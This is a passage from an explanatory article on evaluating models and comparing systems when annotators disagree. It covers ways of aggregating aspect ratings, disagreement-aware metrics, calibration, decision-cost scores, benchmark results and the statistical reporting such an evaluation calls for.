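Another safeguard is to let opposing sides choose the jurors. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026), which is about courts, studies procedures in which each step lets one side either reject or seat a potential juror. The paper shows that a suitable sequence of rejections and selections can guarantee proportional representation. Letting each side fill half the seats doesn't guarantee this, because if 70% of the candidates share a view, the side that favours them can guarantee them only five seats out of ten. Nobody appears to have tried this with predicted jurors, and a team would first have to decide who the opposing sides are.

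### Combining several aspects

Choosing a jury doesn't settle how to combine answers about different aspects. Suppose an image passes only if it is both faithful to the prompt and attractive. Three jurors answer as follows:

| | Faithful? | Attractive? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

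The image passes if the team takes a majority for each aspect first, but fails if it works out each juror's verdict first and then takes a majority of those. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the standard example, in which three judges have to decide whether a contract forbade an action and whether the defendant did it.

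When an image has to satisfy every aspect, combining by aspect is never the stricter method. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes for the legal case that a majority that accepts the whole must also accept each part. When any one aspect is enough, combining by aspect is never the easier test to meet. Suppose a team removes an image if it is violent or sexually explicit. One juror finds it only violent, another finds it only explicit, and the third finds it neither. Neither aspect has a majority, so combining by aspect keeps the image, even though two of the three jurors would remove it.

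The gap can grow with the number of aspects. If 90% of jurors approve each of nine aspects, the share who approve all nine can be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on whether the same people object each time. If the objections are independent, the share is 39%. An image could therefore easily pass on every aspect even though most jurors would reject it.

Even a model that predicts each juror's answers may not give enough information to calculate the verdicts if it predicts each answer separately. Suppose it gives a juror a 60% chance of calling an image faithful and a 60% chance of calling it attractive. The chance of both is 36% only if the two answers are independent, and with a strong halo effect, the chance could be close to 60%. A team that needs verdicts should train the model to predict them directly or to predict the probability of each combination of a juror's answers.

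#### Which order to use

If the team wants to know how many people would accept the image, it should combine by verdict. A user who dislikes the colours doesn't benefit from most other people liking them. This order also suits people who can't judge the aspects separately. The leads who rated images of disability gave one overall rating because they could not consistently judge representation when the image quality was poor.

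Combining by aspect makes more sense when each aspect is a separate requirement and the developer needs to know which one failed. It is also the only option when different people rated different aspects.

When the aspects have right answers, the choice affects the kinds of mistakes a jury makes. Suppose three jurors are each right 80% of the time on each of two aspects, and all their errors are independent:

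| True state of the image | Passes by aspect | Passes by verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both requirements | 80% | 70% |
| Meets only one | 9% | 7% |
| Meets neither | 1% | 0.5% |

Combining by aspect accepts more good images but also slightly more bad ones. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares the two orders in a similar probabilistic way. Such comparisons can help with checks such as whether the requested text is present and correctly spelled, but they can't show which order is right for judgments of taste.

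If the final score is a weighted sum of the aspect ratings, with the same weights for everyone and no missing answers, it doesn't matter whether the team first averages across jurors or combines the aspects. But a high rating for attractiveness can then offset a low one for faithfulness to the prompt. If the team prevents this by setting a minimum for each aspect, the order matters again. Suppose one juror rates an image 5 for faithfulness and 1 for attractiveness, and another rates it 1 and 5. Both averages are 3, which would pass a minimum of 2, but neither juror's own ratings would.

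Another method is to choose the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to the jurors' answers. In the example with three jurors, three sets tie at four changes each: "faithful, attractive, pass", "faithful, not attractive, fail" and "not faithful, attractive, fail". The team then needs another rule to break the tie.

Mathematicians have proved that no method avoids all such problems. For linked questions like these, a rule must always copy the same juror if it accepts any consistent answers from the jurors, always returns a complete and consistent result, adopts every unanimous answer, and decides each question only from the answers to that question.

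#### What to report

It is unclear how often the two orders give different results in practice, as *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes for group decisions in general. A team that has stored every individual answer can calculate both results and report the share of items on which they differ. The choice of order hardly matters if that share is very small, but if it is large, reporting only one of the two pass rates is misleading.

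The report should also state the threshold for each aspect, how the team treated ties and "unsure" answers, and whether it averaged scores or counted votes. The team should fix these rules and the list of aspects before it sees the results, because splitting a question can change the outcome. Suppose "attractive" means having both good colours and good composition, and three jurors answer yes/yes, yes/no and no/yes on those two aspects. Only one juror finds the image attractive, so it fails a majority vote if the team asks about attractiveness directly. If the team asks about colours and composition separately and combines by aspect, the image passes, because two of the three jurors say yes to each.

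## Testing models and comparing systems when annotators disagree

The usual test of a model compares each prediction with the correct answer, but a question of taste may not have one. A team can instead compare the model's predictions with the whole distribution of answers, with individual people's answers, or with the decision it needs to make. The model that does best on one of these comparisons may not do best on another.

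### Scoring a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of people find an image attractive and 40% don't. Three models give "attractive" probabilities of 60%, 99% and 40%. The table shows their scores, calculated with natural logarithms. Lower scores are better.

| Probability of "attractive" | Matches the majority? | Log loss | KL divergence | Brier score | Manhattan distance | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
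| 60% | Yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | Yes | 1.85 | 1.18 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 40% | No | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of annotators answer yes to a question, and three models predict shares of 60%, 99% and 40%. Accuracy against the majority answer gives the 60% and 99% models the same score. It also ranks the 99% model above the 40% model, although 40% is much closer to the actual share. Scoring against each annotator's answer doesn't help, because the 60% and 99% models both predict yes and so match 60% of the answers.

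*Log loss* is another name for cross-entropy. Unlike KL divergence, it gives even a perfect model a worse score on a dataset with more disagreement. Both measures heavily penalize a model for assigning a tiny probability to an answer that some annotators chose. If the overconfident model lowered "not attractive" from 1% to 0.01%, its KL divergence would rise from 1.18 to 3.01. A few such items can dominate an average. This sensitivity is useful if false certainty is dangerous, but it can hide how the model does on ordinary items.

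The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between the predicted and observed shares. It can't exceed 2, so no single item dominates. The same change from 1% to 0.01% raises the score only from 0.30 to 0.32, which makes it a poor test of whether a model recognises rare opinions.

The *Manhattan distance* adds up the absolute differences and is the same as the total variation used in Pandita and colleagues' simulations. It is easy to interpret, but it can give the wrong model a better score, whether each item has one annotator or five. If 10% of people would find a comment ironic, a model that correctly predicts 10% gets an average distance of 0.24 from the answers of five annotators, while a model that predicts 0% gets 0.20. The plain earth mover's distance has the same problem, but log loss and the Brier score don't.

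Comparing entropies shows whether a model's predictions are as spread out as the annotators' answers, but not whether the same answer is most likely in both. The 40% model gets a perfect score because a 40/60 split has the same entropy as a 60/40 split. Researchers often report the correlation between the two entropies across items, which also doesn't show whether their overall levels match. A model whose entropy was always a tenth of the annotators' would have a perfect correlation and still be far too confident.

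For annotator-aware models, *per-annotator error* is the share of individual answers the model gets wrong or, for ratings, the average distance between its prediction and each person's rating. An answer predicted with 51% probability counts the same as one predicted with 99%. As with QuMAB, the results also need to be compared with a baseline that always predicts each person's most common answer.

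### What current systems achieve

The Learning with Disagreements competitions use several of these measures to compare many systems on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the distribution of answers, each annotator's answer, or both. All four datasets were text, whereas the first competition, in 2021, included images.

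The table compares the best result with a baseline that always gives the most common distribution or answer from the training data. Lower scores are better.

| What annotators judged | Distribution, baseline | Distribution, best system | Individuals, baseline | Individuals, best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
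| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

For the two tasks with rating scales, the distribution scores are earth mover's distances in points, and the individual scores are average errors as a share of the scale. The other two tasks use the Manhattan distance for distributions and the share of wrong answers for individual annotators. The organisers adapted both measures for the sentence pairs because annotators could choose several labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), by the team that came second overall, defines the Manhattan distance as above.

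The irony result shows how hard it is to predict individual annotators' answers. The best system predicted 71.1% of them correctly, and a baseline that always gives the most common answer predicted 68.4%. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. The dataset has 506 annotators and nine languages, with about five answers per item on average.

The results for question pairs and sentence pairs look much better, but the three leading systems used the explanations that annotators had written for their answers. An explanation can reveal the answer, and a new item would not come with one. The team Uncertain Mis(Takes) instead had a language model generate explanations for the sentence pairs. Its score of 0.308 on distributions, a statistical tie for first place, is probably a better guide to what a system can do without annotators' help.

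The top three systems overall predicted individual answers first and calculated the distributions from them. The winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many examples of each annotator's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. These examples helped a great deal, while demographic details made almost no difference. The team McMaster, however, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so these results don't show how well the systems would predict new people's answers.

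Earlier competitions used cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it because a 2024 study found that it behaved counterintuitively, and they consider the new measures easier to interpret. But the datasets have only about four or five answers per item, and with so few, the Manhattan distance and the plain earth mover's distance can give better scores to models that ignore rare opinions. Reporting the Brier score as well would show whether this affected the ranking.

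The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in tweets, with six annotators per tweet. The team that ranked first when scored against the majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when scored against the distribution of answers.

### Confident models and divided annotators

Developers often use a model's uncertainty to decide which items a person should check. This works only if the model is uncertain about the items people disagree on. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested whether this holds for eight image classifiers from three families. They trained the classifiers on hard labels and tested them on CIFAR-10H, whose pictures have about 51 annotators each, and FER+, a set of faces for which up to ten annotators chose one of eight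 emotions.

The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and the annotators' entropy was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight models raised it only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57. All eight models chose the same answer on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images even though the annotators disagreed.

The 50.4% sounds worse than it is, because Singh and Pakrashi count an image as divided if even one annotator dissents. If each of 51 annotators had a 2% chance of clicking the wrong button, 64% of the images would count as divided without any difference of opinion, and the actual figure was 64.4%. The average entropy on CIFAR-10H was 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what two dissenters out of 51 would produce. Most models were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 images where the models agreed but the annotators didn't.

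The FER+ result is more worrying because its average entropy was 0.247, whereas one dissenter in ten would produce only 0.156. But agreement between the models was still somewhat informative. They all agreed on 81% of the faces on which annotators were unanimous and on 46% of the others. On CIFAR-10H, the figures were 93% and 78%. A better count would include only images on which a substantial minority of annotators, such as 20%, dissented.

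Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, found that a more accurate model may be barely closer to people's answers. In the data they studied, ten people answered each question about a photograph and said whether they were confident. The researchers kept only questions with at least two different answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Total variation (halved) | KL divergence | Entropy difference |
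|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 67.1% | 0.448 | 1.886 | 0.555 |
| BEiT3 | 84.2% | 0.436 | 1.701 | 0.541 |

BEiT3 was 17 percentage points more accurate but only slightly closer to the annotators on the other measures. Accuracy is also a lenient measure, because an answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten annotators gave it. The models used different sets of questions, but the two sets had very similar levels of uncertainty.

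However, Lan and colleagues calculate the annotators' distribution in an unusual way. They score each answer by the average confidence of the people who gave it, however many there were. If nine people confidently say "green" and one confidently says "blue", both answers appear to get the same weight. In one of their examples, "yellow" and "blue" have weights similar to that of "green", the most common answer. The results therefore probably exaggerate how far the models are from the actual shares of answers.

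### Why ordinary calibration fails

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. *Expected calibration error* groups predictions by confidence and measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Developers often reduce this error with *temperature scaling*, which divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident.

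When annotators disagree, a model's test result depends on which answer counts as correct. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that the majority answer is the wrong standard. Suppose 60% of people find each of 100 images attractive. The majority answer is always "attractive", so a model that correctly predicts 60% for each image appears underconfident by 40 percentage points, while a model that predicts 100% appears perfectly calibrated.

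When Lan and colleagues chose the temperature that best matched BEiT3's confidence to its accuracy, calibration error fell from 0.094 to 0.039, but KL divergence from the annotators rose from 1.701 to 3.232. Choosing a temperature to match the annotators instead reduced the divergence to 0.647. This temperature was 2.0, the highest value in the range they had tried when tuning for accuracy, so a higher one might have fitted the annotators' unusually even distributions better.

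*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a small simulation. Two groups of points had a clear label, and annotators split 70/30 on a third. Temperature scaling on majority votes lowered the calibration error against those votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against randomly drawn annotator answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

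Their simplest remedy keeps temperature scaling but chooses T by minimising cross-entropy with the soft labels. A more flexible version, Dirichlet-Soft, also learns how to combine the logits of different answers. The table shows calibration error against randomly drawn answers for one image model and one language model:

| Method | CIFAR-10H | Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 4.97% | 27.79% |
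| Temperature from majority votes | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Temperature from soft labels | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| Temperature from one random answer per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| Temperature from smoothed majority votes | 1.57% | 4.16% |
| Dirichlet-Soft | 1.25% | 2.57% |

One random answer per item works about as well as the full soft label because the method estimates only one number, T, and the random differences cancel out over thousands of items. A team that has kept some individual answers can therefore apply the method with little extra effort.

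The smoothed method needs only majority votes. It takes the model's average uncertainty about the majority answer and spreads it evenly over all the possible answers. It works well here, but it doesn't account for how much people disagree, so it would give the same temperature if a 9–1 split became a 6–4 split with the same winner. Checking the result on some items that several people have answered is safer. Tao and colleagues also report improvements on two sets of skin images, but they generated the annotators' answers for those images with a statistical model.

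A model can be perfectly calibrated without identifying which items divide annotators. Suppose annotators agree unanimously on half the images and split 60/40 on the rest. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 80% on every image has no calibration error, because 80% of all answers match its predictions. The Brier score penalizes the error on each image. On CIFAR-10H, switching from majority votes to soft labels reduced calibration error by about two thirds, but the Brier score fell only from 0.112 to 0.110. The model mostly became less confident overall, without getting much better at identifying divisive images.

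### Scoring the decision instead

A website that has to keep or remove a comment may not care whether a model predicts 60% or 70%, as long as it makes the right decision. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, therefore score the decision and give more weight to clear cases. For yes/no questions, the cost of an error depends on the votes:

cost = |log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

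A wrong decision receives a penalty of 2.40 if the annotators voted 10–0, 0.34 if they voted 6–4 and 0 if they were tied. The *normalised excess cost* is the model's total penalty divided by the total penalty for getting every item wrong.

Suppose a test has 50 comments with a 10–0 vote and 50 with a 6–4 vote. One model makes five mistakes, all on unanimous comments, and another makes five, all on divided ones. Both have an error rate of 5%, but the first model's normalised excess cost is 8.8% and the second's is 1.2%.

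On a large collection of online comments, a simple toxicity classifier had an error rate of 5.3% and a normalised excess cost of 1.8%, so most of its errors were on comments that divided people. The gap was smaller on turkey photographs that annotators had checked for injuries. One model had an error rate of 6.7% and an excess cost of 4.2%, and a better model had 4.8% and 2.3%. Giving high-cost items more weight in training did not consistently help.

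This is a good measure for a product that only makes yes/no decisions. A 6–4 vote is weak evidence that the opposite decision would be a serious mistake, and the model doesn't have to reproduce the exact split to do well on this measure. The measure ignores the model's confidence, so it can't replace a distribution score if the product shows probabilities or sends uncertain cases to a person. It also rarely changed which method scored better, and its rank correlation with the ordinary error rate was about 0.95 to 0.98.

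The costs also depend on how many people voted. A unanimous vote of two people gives a cost of 1.10, less than half the cost of a 10–0 vote. If the number of annotators varies across a dataset, the score gives extra weight to comments that happened to have more annotators. Using the vote margin instead lowered the result for toxic comments slightly, to 1.63%, but a cost based on entropy halved it to 0.86%. A team should therefore choose the formula before seeing the results.

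A mistake can be harmful even when the vote is close. If four of ten annotators belong to the group that a comment insults and only those four call it harmful, the formula counts a mistake on that comment as minor. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge this risk and recommend reporting who the annotators were and checking whether low agreement is more common on items about particular groups.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

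A model that gives one answer per item can't agree with everyone. On the 60/40 image, it can match at most 60% of people. For a whole dataset, researchers can estimate the limit from how often two annotators disagree. If a share m of people give the majority answer to a yes/no question, two people disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). In the toxicity data from the jury experiments, that rate was 35.9%, so m is about 77%. A model that gives one answer per comment could therefore match at most about 77% of individual answers, or less if some comments are more divisive than others.

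An annotator-aware model can exceed this limit, but people's inconsistency still limits its accuracy. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, annotators repeated 74.4% of their answers about offensive language when asked again. By the same calculation, even a perfect model of each annotator could predict at most about 85% of their answers to those items.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that the standard test can greatly overstate a model's performance. They used *ROC AUC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on the standard test but 0.73 when they compared its predictions with individual annotators' stable opinions.

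The researchers first estimated how consistently each annotator answered and tried to remove the inconsistency. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, calls the remaining answers "primary labels" and says they reflect how each annotator usually labels similar language. The correction therefore aims to count lasting disagreements but not slips. It has to infer each person's consistency from how they label similar comments, which is less direct than asking them the same question twice.

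A better classifier might not be able to reverse all of the fall to 0.73. Suppose 80% of people find each comment in one half of a dataset toxic, and 20% find each comment in the other half toxic. A model that ranks every comment in the first half above every comment in the second has a ROC AUC of 1 against the majority but only 0.80 against individual answers. No other single ranking would do better against individual answers. A team should report this ceiling next to the model's score, so that readers can see how much a better model could improve the score.

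*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of participants agreed when Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, rated content as 90% likely to be toxic. A website that removed everything above that score would often remove comments that a given reader considered acceptable.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose five annotators compare images from systems A and B on 500 prompts. They prefer A on 64%, 60%, 57%, 47% and 42% of the prompts, for an average of 54%. If all 2,500 judgements were independent, the standard error would be one percentage point and A's lead would look conclusive. But two of the five annotators prefer B, and the standard error based on the differences between annotators is about four points, so another five annotators could easily favour B on average.

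Judging more prompts would not solve this problem, because the same five people would still decide. To include both sources of uncertainty, a team can use a *bootstrap*:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test contains at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw as many annotators as took part in the same way, and keep each person's answers together.
3. Calculate the difference between the systems from the selected prompts and annotators.
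4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Each draw should use the same prompts and annotators for both systems, so that an easy prompt or a generous annotator doesn't favour either of them. With only five annotators, the range is still a rough estimate and tends to be too narrow. Learning with Disagreements tested whether differences between systems held across items, but not across annotators. On the two datasets with four annotators each, a significant difference is therefore weak evidence of how the systems would do with four other people.

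#### Results behind the average

A single average can also hide differences in how systems fail. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained on the data had fairly similar overall scores. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many harmless comments about gender, including religious advice on modest dress, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. Moderators would therefore choose different models depending on whether they worry more about censorship or abuse.

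Soft labels moved the smaller models' predictions closer to the annotators' answers on divided comments but further from them on unanimous ones. A team should therefore report results separately by level of agreement. It should also report them for each aspect, because a combined score depends on how much weight each aspect gets.

Results for groups of annotators need sample sizes and uncertainty ranges, since a group may contain only a few people. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between groups without setting a standard for what would be fair. For example, a team could require in advance that no group's error be more than five percentage points above the average.

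#### Would another panel give the same ranking?

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) make a stable ranking the main goal of *STABLEVAL*. They repeatedly rank the systems using answers from only some of the annotators, and compare each result with the full panel's ranking. A majority vote can be unstable because removing one person may reverse a close vote.

STABLEVAL uses Dawid and Skene's approach but keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing one. If a response has a 70% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong, its score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. A system's score is the average of its responses' scores.

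The table shows how much the systems' ranks varied when the researchers changed the panel, measured as an average standard deviation. Lower values mean more stable ranks.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| Abusive conversations (ConvAbuse) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of summaries (QAGS) | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
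| Medical summaries (MSLR) | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was more stable than majority voting on one dataset, no different on two, and worse on the smallest, which has only 78 annotations. Even on MT-Bench, both methods ranked all six systems in the same order with the full panel. The paper says STABLEVAL's scores consistently had less error than majority voting in simulations, but its results show more error with three labels per item.

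A ranking can be stable without being good; an alphabetical ranking of the systems, for example, would be stable. STABLEVAL can also gain stability by giving less weight to annotators with a consistent minority taste, as Dawid and Skene's model does.

The test is useful with any scoring method. A team can split its annotators at random into two panels and check whether both rank the systems in the same order. It can also repeat the ranking with one group of annotators left out at a time. If the ranking changes in either case, the team can report which systems are too close to separate and which annotators' answers determine their order.

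### What a report should disclose

A report on a model or a comparison of systems should state:

- who the annotators were, how the team recruited them and how many judged each item;
- the exact questions and answer options, and how the team treated ties, "unsure" answers and missing answers;
- the raw agreement, the version of alpha and the frequency of each answer;
- the formula for every score, with a simple baseline and an estimate of the highest score that disagreement allows;
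- whether the model had seen the test annotators' earlier answers or their explanations;
- the results for each aspect, group and level of agreement, with the number of people and items behind them;
- the uncertainty from resampling both items and annotators, and how often another panel changed the ranking;
- where readers can find the individual answers, or why the team can't publish them.
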